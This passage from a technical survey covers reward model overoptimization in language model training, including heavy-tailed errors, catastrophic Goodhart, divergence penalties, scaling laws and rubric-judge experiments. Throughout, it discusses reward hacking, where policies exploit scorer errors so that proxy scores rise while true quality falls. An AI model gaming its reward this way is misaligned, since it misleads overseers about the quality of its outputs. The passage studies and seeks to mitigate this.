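| Power law, as above | 16 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

Under the power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 101, so a score of 101 gives almost no information about the output's worth. The calibration curve therefore rises at first and then returns to the average worth of all outputs.

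In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found the same pattern with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. As they kept a smaller fraction of top-scored outputs, mean true reward levelled off under exponential errors. Under power-law errors, it rose and then fell back to 0.5, its value without any selection. This happened even though score and true reward had a correlation above 0.99 over all outputs.

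### A high mean score at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. For any target mean score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t. Lower the probability of all other outputs to compensate, and keep relative probabilities within each group as they were. Outputs above the threshold score more than t, so together they contribute more than c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

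(c/t) × log(1 ÷ reference probability of a score above t).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression shrinks to zero as t rises. The next table shows the construction applied to scores that follow the power law above, with c = 10.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Score gain | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
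| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10^−15 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10,000,000 | 10^−21 | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

The gain stays at 15 because scores above t average 1.5t. Chi-squared divergence rises down the table because the weight on the top outputs grows from ten million to 10^15, while KL divergence falls. With light tails, raising the threshold in this construction does not lower the KL divergence. For exponentially distributed scores with a mean of 1, a gain of 10 comes with a KL divergence of about 10 at any threshold. For normal scores, the divergence grows with the threshold and reaches about 5,000 at t = 1,000.

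Another theorem extends the result to language models, which choose one token at a time. The score depends only on the finished text, so some set of next-token probabilities produces exactly the distribution over outputs that the construction requires.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails when scores have heavy tails. The formula weights outputs in proportion to e^(score/β), and for heavy-tailed scores the mean of this quantity is infinite at every β. There is then no best policy, because every policy can be improved on. A language model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore call scores effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and fit a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover.

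### What happens to true reward

In the last row of the table, the policy has moved only one millionth of its probability. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean true reward has changed by at most a millionth, so error makes up almost all of the 15-point score gain. This amplifies errors in senses (a) and (b), and also in sense (c) if milder optimization had already improved the outputs. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove similarly that, for any light-tailed true reward, the mean returns to its value under the reference policy as KL divergence goes to zero.

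The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training against a KL penalty is more likely to drive up both the score and the KL divergence, and that true reward might rise too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL limit because, once scores are high, a policy at the limit can raise its score further by giving up quality and using the freed divergence on more severely overrated outputs. They support this with a simplified model but do not prove it.

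Heavy-tailed errors can also cause problems for methods that don't use KL divergence, such as quantilizers, which keep only outputs that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, mean true reward approaches the reference policy's mean as the threshold rises. Their proof requires a condition on the errors slightly stronger than heavy tails. A quantilizer's cap on the weights limits the score gain, but under these conditions, loosening the cap eventually erases any gain in true reward made under a tighter one.

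Their contrary result covers light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward. If true reward has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty can reach any mean true reward, however high, when β is small enough. As explained earlier, independent errors leave mean true reward the same as if the policy had optimized true reward directly at that β. The stated conditions are slightly too loose, because exponential errors with mean 1 count as light-tailed, yet no best policy exists for them once β is 1 or less. The argument works for errors whose tails fall faster than every exponential, such as normal errors.

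The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent of true reward. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on selection by threshold, calls this assumption implausible because proxies usually go wrong in particular domains. In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues, errors are confined to mediocre outputs, so they depend on true reward. Mean true reward then returns to zero, its starting value, as the score threshold rises, even though the errors are light-tailed.

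Dependence between true reward and error can be harmful even when both are normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the two to be correlated and prove that mean true reward still rises without limit if true reward varies more than the error. But if the error's standard deviation is twice that of true reward and the correlation is −0.75, their formula implies that mean true reward falls by 0.25 points for each extra point of score.

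Heavy tails can do more harm when errors also depend on true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors have the same mean and variance at every level of true reward, but a heavier tail for worse outputs. Tighter selection then drives mean true reward towards minus infinity. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the least valuable outputs have the largest errors, and mean true reward falls to its minimum of zero.

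They also report that, when policies are compared at the same score threshold, mean true reward falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. This seems to contradict the rest of this literature, but a lighter tail also puts fewer outputs above any high threshold. The difference disappears when the policies keep the same fraction of outputs. In the limit, mean true reward equals that fraction, however heavy the tail is.

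### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, but were still consistent with a light tail.

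Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, not much above ordinary text, and Llama 7B-chat would almost never generate it. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama 7B-chat, but its mean score would be less than 0.03 higher. Best-of-N would need about 1.7 million draws to reach the same divergence, and it would raise the mean score far more.

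The measurements date from 2024 and the models are even older, so the result is weak evidence about the reward models that developers use now. The measurements are also of scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce them only if heavy tails in the true reward cancelled the errors out. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might have found higher scores.

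If reward models have light tails, heavy tails cannot explain the falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward is the more likely cause, since the features that earn an output an undeserved score may also make it worse.

### What a higher-order limit guarantees

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang and colleagues study scores with sub-Weibull tails. For some scale K and some positive θ, the chance that a score lies more than x from zero is at most

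2 × e^(−(x/K)^θ).

The parameter θ limits how heavy the tails can be. A value of 2 allows tails like the normal distribution's, 1 allows tails like the exponential's, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 puts a finite bound on the score gain. For a divergence of D, the bound grows as (D + a constant)^(1/θ), so it loosens quickly as D increases when the tail is heavy.

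Power laws have heavier tails than any sub-Weibull distribution, and for them some Rényi orders above 1 fail to bound the gain. If scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, the construction in the table above also drives the Rényi divergence to zero at every order below 1.5, but orders above 1.5 do bound the gain. A developer who wants protection from power-law errors therefore needs to know roughly how heavy the tail is before choosing an order.

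The theorem shows that the gain is finite but gives a poor idea of its size. At order 2 with θ = 1/2, its constants make the bound more than 300 times the scale of the scores even when the divergence is zero, meaning the policy has not changed. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound in the previous section correctly gives zero in that case. Both bounds limit how far the score can rise, but neither ensures that any of the rise is true reward.

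Best-of-N needs no explicit limit, because no weight exceeds N and its Rényi divergence is therefore at most log N at every order. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its score gain grows at most in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ). This growth is still much faster for heavy tails than for light ones. The next table again assumes N equally good outputs with independent errors, and gives the mean error of the output that best-of-N selects. Errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every column.

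| N | Normal errors | Weibull errors, θ = 1/2 | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 21 | 32 |

The typical size of the errors therefore predicts the optimizer's curse only roughly at N = 64, and hardly at all at N = 10,000.

### An experiment with heavy-tailed scores

Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties in training. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on conversations, then optimized it with GRPO against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. A stronger reward model, not used in training, supplied the gold reward. They fixed β at 1 and compared Rényi orders from 1 (which is KL) to 10.

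The experiments varied how heavy the tails were by raising the size of each score to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. Suppose two outputs score 2.9 and 3. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy gives the second a weight only 1.1 times that of the first. Raising the scores to the eighth power turns them into about 5,000 and 6,560, and the ratio of the weights becomes about e^1,559. Under penalties of higher order, weights grow only as a power of the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold. At order 2 with a threshold of zero, the ratio for the same raised scores would be 1.3.

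The results matched this contrast. Under KL with the heavier tails, gold reward rose, then collapsed while the proxy score kept climbing. Under orders 2 to 10, gold reward rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference in a separate test, where they left the reward model's scores unaltered and training exploited the model's weaknesses.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the shape of the penalty. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so a higher order at the same β also means a stronger penalty. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented the collapse too. Raising scores to a power also makes the effects of shape and strength hard to separate, because it makes large scores much larger relative to β and so weakens the penalty on outputs with those scores.

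A plot of gold reward against proxy score partly answers the objection, since it compares policies at similar proxy scores rather than similar settings. Under KL, gold reward began to fall as the proxy score rose, while at the higher orders it kept rising. But the plot covers only the proxy scores each run reached, so a higher-order run that stopped below the scores where KL failed would look safe without having been tested there. A sweep of β at each order would resolve the objection.

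The supporting evidence also has gaps. Zhang and colleagues report that the mean of e^(−0.4 × score) grew more than a millionfold as evidence that the power transform makes tails heavier. Because of the negative sign, this figure reflects extremely low scores, whereas the danger comes from extremely high ones. They repeated the experiment with random heavy-tailed noise added to the scores, and gold reward again levelled off at orders 2 to 10. They did not include a KL run in that version, so it cannot show that KL does worse.

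The transform also preserves the ranking of outputs, so best-of-N selects the same outputs with the same probabilities, and true reward does not change. For methods that use only ranks, a heavy tail in the scores matters only if it reflects errors that have changed the order.

### When wrong answers' scores spread more

Best-of-N's success therefore depends on which outputs rank highest. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study this in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. On these tasks, best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scored right answer scores higher than the highest-scored wrong one.

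Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, with a higher mean for right answers and a larger standard deviation for wrong ones. With few draws, the difference in means decides most contests, and accuracy rises with N. With many draws, the winners come from far out in each tail, where the larger spread matters more, and accuracy falls towards zero. The largest of N standard normal draws is roughly √(2 log N), so the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

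N = exp(gap² ÷ (2 × spread difference²)),

where the gap is between the two means and the spread difference is between the two standard deviations. A gap of 1 and a spread difference of 0.3 give N = 259.

Yano and colleagues present this as an approximate crossover, not as the best value of N, and the two can be far apart. If half of all answers are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, accuracy rises from 50% at N = 1 to a peak of about 71% near N = 15, then falls to about 64% by the crossover at N = 259. Reducing the difference between the standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.1 moves the crossover to about 5 × 10^21, far beyond any practical number of draws.

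This decline can occur even without heavy-tailed errors, since normal distributions have light tails. It requires only that the reward model's scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones, which violates the independence assumption in Kwa and colleagues' positive result. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail in the overall scores can be harmless if it comes from right answers.

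They tested the model on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the higher variance, which is the condition for an eventual decline. But overall accuracy kept rising, from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192 with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the scorer. On the problems where the team identified reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Stopping sampling at the estimated crossover limited the fall to 8.6% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

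Few problems showed the decline, probably in part because variance depends on both tails. On grade-school maths problems, most of the reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Very low scores increase the variance, but best-of-N never selects the answers that receive them. A developer who wants to predict a decline should therefore compare how often right and wrong answers reach the highest scores.

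### Capping the score

The simplest way to prevent infinite gains is to bound the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and that researchers training agents on Atari games already clip each reward to between −1 and 1. In the power-law example, a KL divergence of 0.15 was enough for a score gain of 15. If the developer capped scores at 100, moving probability to outputs at the cap would gain only about 1.7 at the same divergence, and about 0.05 at a divergence of 0.0024.

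A cap erases real differences between extreme outcomes when true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses can dominate the total. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one. A cap also leaves errors of ordinary size unchanged, and it doesn't correct the ranking. An overrated output that scored highest before clipping still scores highest afterwards, although others may now tie with it.

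## How does true reward change as optimization against a reward model increases?

In many experiments, mean true reward rises as optimization gets stronger, then levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this curve systematically, in 2022, and most later studies of overoptimization borrow their design.

### A reward model in place of people

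Measuring the curve directly would take a huge number of human judgements, because the effects are small and every strength of optimization needs its own measurement. Gao and colleagues therefore used a second reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. Its score is the gold reward, the experiment's substitute for true reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of outputs and marked the output with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

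Most experiments optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The team used best-of-N, with N up to 60,000, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually without a KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled gold reward to a variance of 1.

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned the right answer, a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

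### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two formulas fitted the average gold reward well:

- best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-N formula using only results up to N = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

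Each formula has a single peak, where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and gold reward there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and gold reward there is b times that distance.

The next table uses invented coefficients, with a = 1 for best-of-N, a = 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and b = 0.2 for both.

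| KL divergence | N needed for best-of-N | Gold reward, best-of-N | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | about 150 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | about 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | – | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | – | – | 1.39 |
| 400 | – | – | 0.02 |

With these numbers, a developer who draws 16 times as many outputs as the best N loses only 4% of the gain. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so best-of-N moves past its peak slowly. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, however, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can continue past the peak.

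The reinforcement learning peak is also far more sensitive to b than the best-of-N peak. Lowering b by a quarter, to 0.15, moves the best-of-N peak from a KL divergence of 6.25 to 11.1 and raises its height from 1.25 to 1.67. The same one-quarter reduction moves the reinforcement learning peak from a KL divergence of 54.6 to about 400 and doubles its height. A small error in estimating b can therefore throw off the predicted location of the peak by a large factor.

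### What makes the peak higher

Under both methods, the coefficient b fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fit proxies of every size, so larger reward models helped almost entirely by making true reward decline later and more gently.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve gold reward after optimization, but one pass through 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

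Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during optimization. If the coefficients stay the same in each of k rounds and the distances from each round can be added together, final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. In the invented example, retraining once, halfway to the old peak, would add about 1.0 to a gold reward of 1.48. The estimate must fail for large k because it grows without limit.

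### What the coefficients measure

The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line with d. If its slope is s, then under the best-of-N formula

error's share of the score gain = 1 − (a − b·d)/s.

The errors' share of the gain starts at 1 − a/s and grows steadily with distance. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and an invented s of 1.5, it is 33% at the start and 67% at the peak of gold reward. So whenever b is positive, optimization amplifies errors in sense (b), where they make up a growing share of the gain, well before it amplifies them in sense (c), where true reward falls.

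Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between s and a to regressional Goodhart, the constant loss from selecting on noise, and b mostly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the reward model on unfamiliar outputs. This is an interpretation of the fit. The straight line for the proxy score is also rough, and it predicted scores at higher KL divergences poorly.

The fall in gold reward means that the reward model's errors either depend on gold reward or are not normally distributed, for example because they have a heavy tail. If the errors were normal and independent of gold reward, a higher score would always make a higher gold reward more likely, whatever the distribution of gold reward, so gold reward could not fall.

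Later evidence supports the explanation based on unfamiliar outputs. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the outputs of their training runs by whether every token was plausible given the reward model's training data. They paired each output with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with plausible outputs and 58.1% of the rest; guessing would give 50%. The implausible outputs became more common as training went on.

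### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N compared

Gao and colleagues found that, at the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved gold reward less than best-of-N but also overoptimized less. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy score, though reinforcement learning had lower gold reward at first and reached a higher peak.

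Stiennon and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges in 2020. When summaries from best-of-N and PPO had the same average proxy score, annotators rated them about equally, even though the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the reference policy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how much of that distance is unnecessary. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each output a log weight of score/β plus a constant. Taking the mean of score = β × log weight + constant under the optimized policy, and subtracting its mean under the reference policy, gives

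largest possible score gain = β × (KL divergence + reversed KL divergence).

When scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, both divergences equal 1/(2β²). The largest gain is then √(2 × KL divergence), which is linear in d, roughly as Gao and colleagues observed. The formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues present as disproving this square-root rule does so only for scores with other distributions.

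In their tests on models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. The calculation reweights 10,000 reference outputs per prompt, so it cannot cover KL divergences above log 10,000, or about 9.2. It also considers only the proxy score, so a method close to the limit may just be exploiting the reward model's errors more efficiently.

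When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward, so the extra score appears to have been essentially all error. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much as stopping training early would have. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, and they tested only PPO, which already limits how far each update can move the policy.

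### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO, which trains a policy directly on human comparisons, also overoptimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO, which uses a quadratic loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of β. Their gold reward was the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

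This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the loosest constraints, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results support the rise and fall but not one formula over the other.

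Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all. This is consistent with the earlier results, because these methods use the same network as both policy and implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. If annotators compare answers A and B twice and prefer each once, the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. A policy can therefore move nearly all its probability to a third answer, which no annotator has seen, without increasing the loss. In a small simulated task, policies trained with each of the three methods put substantial probability on sequences missing from the data.

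### Larger models and noisier labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured gold reward on 128 new prompts for N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward over all N.

This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. With noisy labels, the fit was only slightly weaker than the one reported earlier, and the formula explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well, but straight lines in M and √M fitted far worse. Because growth is this slow, raising the peak takes much more data. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing it by 10% means going from 10,000 comparisons to about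 69,000.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. The achievable gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. A KL limit should therefore grow with log M, since optimizing past that point adds risk without any guaranteed gain. Their data came from best-of-N and exponential weights on sampled outputs, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

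The contribution of label noise is less clear. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework in which prompted language models simulate annotators, attributes most of the overoptimization it produced to noise. With reward models trained on noise-free labels, win rates kept rising with N. When the experimenters flipped labels at random, the lowest tested rate that led to a decline was 25%. But noise can't be necessary in general, since Gao and colleagues saw declines with noise-free labels. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, which is another source of error.

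### Language models as judges

Developers now often replace the trained reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a rubric, but true reward still rises and then falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The stronger judge's grades served as the gold reward. The table shows the percentage of the rubric score that the gold judge awarded.

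| Policy size | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

For the largest model on medical questions, the gold score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The drop in gold score after the peak doesn't shrink steadily as the policy gets larger, which again suggests that the scorer matters more than the policy's size.

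Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the scorer's quality in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. With the weaker judge, the model's performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and a quarter of the gain was gone by step 450. With the stronger judge, performance was still rising when training ended.

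They also took the rubric criteria that the training judge had started to mark as satisfied and measured the share that three leading models all rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weaker judge, the starting share and the rise were about the same.

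The training judge's score did not reveal overoptimization, since it peaked at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the three-model panel's score rose, and in all four main runs it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

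### Human ratings and checkable answers

Few studies collect human ratings over a long range of optimization, and not all of them find a decline. *DMoERM* (2024), which proposes a reward model with several specialized parts, reports win rates from human raters on 100 prompts at each of three optimization strengths. The win rates kept rising, to about 87% at N = 6,000 and about 68% after 3,000 PPO steps. Three checkpoints could miss a peak between them, and a win rate tracks true reward only if the opponent stays the same. But the result is compatible with the formulas, which put the peak beyond the tested range if the reward model is good enough.

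Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold model. Yano and colleagues prove that going from one draw to two raises accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. This is because the reward model's choice matters only when one draw is right and the other wrong, and choosing between them at random would leave accuracy unchanged. The reward model's accuracy on such pairs therefore predicts how task accuracy first changes as draws are added, while task accuracy after many draws depends on the highest scores that right and wrong answers receive.

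Average accuracy over many problems can rise with N, the number of answers drawn per problem, even while accuracy on some problems falls. A rising average can also hide how little of the available gain a reward model captures. If 5% of a model's answers to a problem are right, a perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever one is drawn, would succeed 96% of the time with 64 draws. Yano and colleagues found that with real reward models, accuracy often levelled off, fell, or rose more slowly than with a perfect selector, and that the gap often widened as N grew.

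Checkers used in practice also make mistakes, and heavy sampling makes it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic checker. Human experts re-examined the passing answers and found more false passes among problems that had needed more attempts.

Suppose a checker passes 1 in 1,000 wrong answers. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, fewer than 1% of passing answers are wrong. On a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts, about 91% are wrong, because the checker passes wrong answers at the same rate but there are far fewer right ones.

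### What a gold model can miss

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the gap between their gold model and what people want. If the proxy and gold models share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly, outputs that exploit it also get high gold scores. The gold curve can then keep rising after people would have started rating the outputs lower.

A gold model can also fail on the unusual outputs that strong optimization finds. On the riddle about holes, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole that lets water into its cavity. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge answer. Such errors could make the measured decline too small or too large.

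Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge cannot explain their results, because it would shift the whole gold-score curve up or down rather than make it fall as the proxy score rises. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce a false decline. But the policy's late answers had also become more uniform and template-like, which suggests real exploitation.

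A stronger judge doesn't help if it applies the same flawed standard. Each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model, but strong judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

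## Do experiments that change the divergence find less exploitation of errors?

In several experiments, policies reportedly exploited a reward model's errors less under a chi-squared or similar penalty than under KL. Most of these experiments also changed how strongly the policy was optimized for the score, and weaker optimization reduces exploitation under any divergence. The experiment closest to a controlled test tuned each penalty separately, and chi-squared did better in 8 of 13 comparisons. None of the experiments compared policies with equal score gains, although one plotted the kind of curve that could allow this.

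### Conditions of a fair comparison

Two penalties with the same β usually differ in strength. In the earlier example, five equally likely outputs score 0 to 4, and only the top score is wrong, because that output is truly worth 0. The table shows mean true reward under each penalty, compared with 1.20 under the reference policy.

| Basis of comparison | KL | Chi-squared | Chi-squared's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
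| Same β (1) | 0.91 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| Same mean score (3) | 1.16 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| Best β for each | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.15 |

At β = 1, the mean score is 3.45 under KL but only 3.00 under chi-squared, so the KL policy has optimized the faulty scores further. Raising KL's β to 1.77 lowers its mean score to 3.00 and removes half of chi-squared's lead. The other half comes from the shape of the weights. Comparing the penalties at their respective best β values is also fair, but it shows instead how much true reward each can achieve when a developer can measure true reward well enough to tune β.

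Matching the divergences doesn't work either, because KL and chi-squared are in different units. The same problem affects any measure of success that includes the penalty. In a small simulation with 10 possible actions, Wu and colleagues found that a mixture of chi-squared and KL left a smaller gap to the best policy than KL alone. But they measured each gap in mean true reward minus the penalty in use, so the two gaps are on different scales. Near a weight of 1, the mixed penalty is three times as steep as KL, so a small error in the estimated rewards moves the policy a third as far and adds about a third as much to the gap. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy from moving would leave no gap.

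The most informative experiment would vary β for each penalty and plot true reward against proxy score. The curves would need to cover the same range of scores and extend well beyond the reference policy, since all the smooth penalties lead to nearly the same policy for small steps. The Rényi experiments on heavy-tailed scores did not trace such curves because they held β at 1 for every order.

### A rule that adapts to each prompt

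Hsu and colleagues compared exponential weights, linear weights and a rule that moves between the two. Their method, Best-of-Tails, needs no training and has four steps:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy, score them, and rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate a tail index κ from the top √N scores. An output's gap is 1 minus its score. For each output in the top group, take the log of the next-best output's gap divided by this output's gap, where the next-best output is the first one below the group. The average of these logs is κ.
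3. Set the order α to 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median tail index over all prompts.
4. Pick one of the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to (1 + (α − 1) × score/β)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, the probabilities become exponential in the score, as under a KL penalty. At α = 2, they are linear in the score, as under a chi-squared penalty.

Suppose N is 16, the four highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84, and the fifth is 0.68. The tail index is then 1.73. With κ₀ = 0.1, which the paper uses to illustrate the rule, α is 1.95 and the weights are almost linear. If the five highest scores are instead 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52, the tail index is 0.11 and α is 1.53.

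Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score close to a fixed maximum, not that a few have enormous scores. In their model, the fraction of outputs that score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), so a larger κ means a heavier tail. At κ = 4, 56% of outputs score within 0.1 of the maximum, while at κ = 0.25 only one in 10,000 does. Bounded scores rule out catastrophic Goodhart, so these experiments cannot show whether a different divergence would prevent it.

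The case for adapting α rests on an upper bound on lost true reward. The bound is a sampling error plus the Cauchy–Schwarz limit on the reward model's mean error, minus the score gain. When many outputs score near the maximum, the bound is lower for linear weights, because exponential weights sharply increase the possible error as β falls. When high scores are rare, the bound is lower for exponential weights, because they raise the score more. However, the analysis compares the two at equal β. When many outputs score near the maximum, its formulas give exponential weights up to twice the score gain of linear weights, so part of the extra risk comes from stronger optimization.

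The experiments used three sets of questions with checkable answers:

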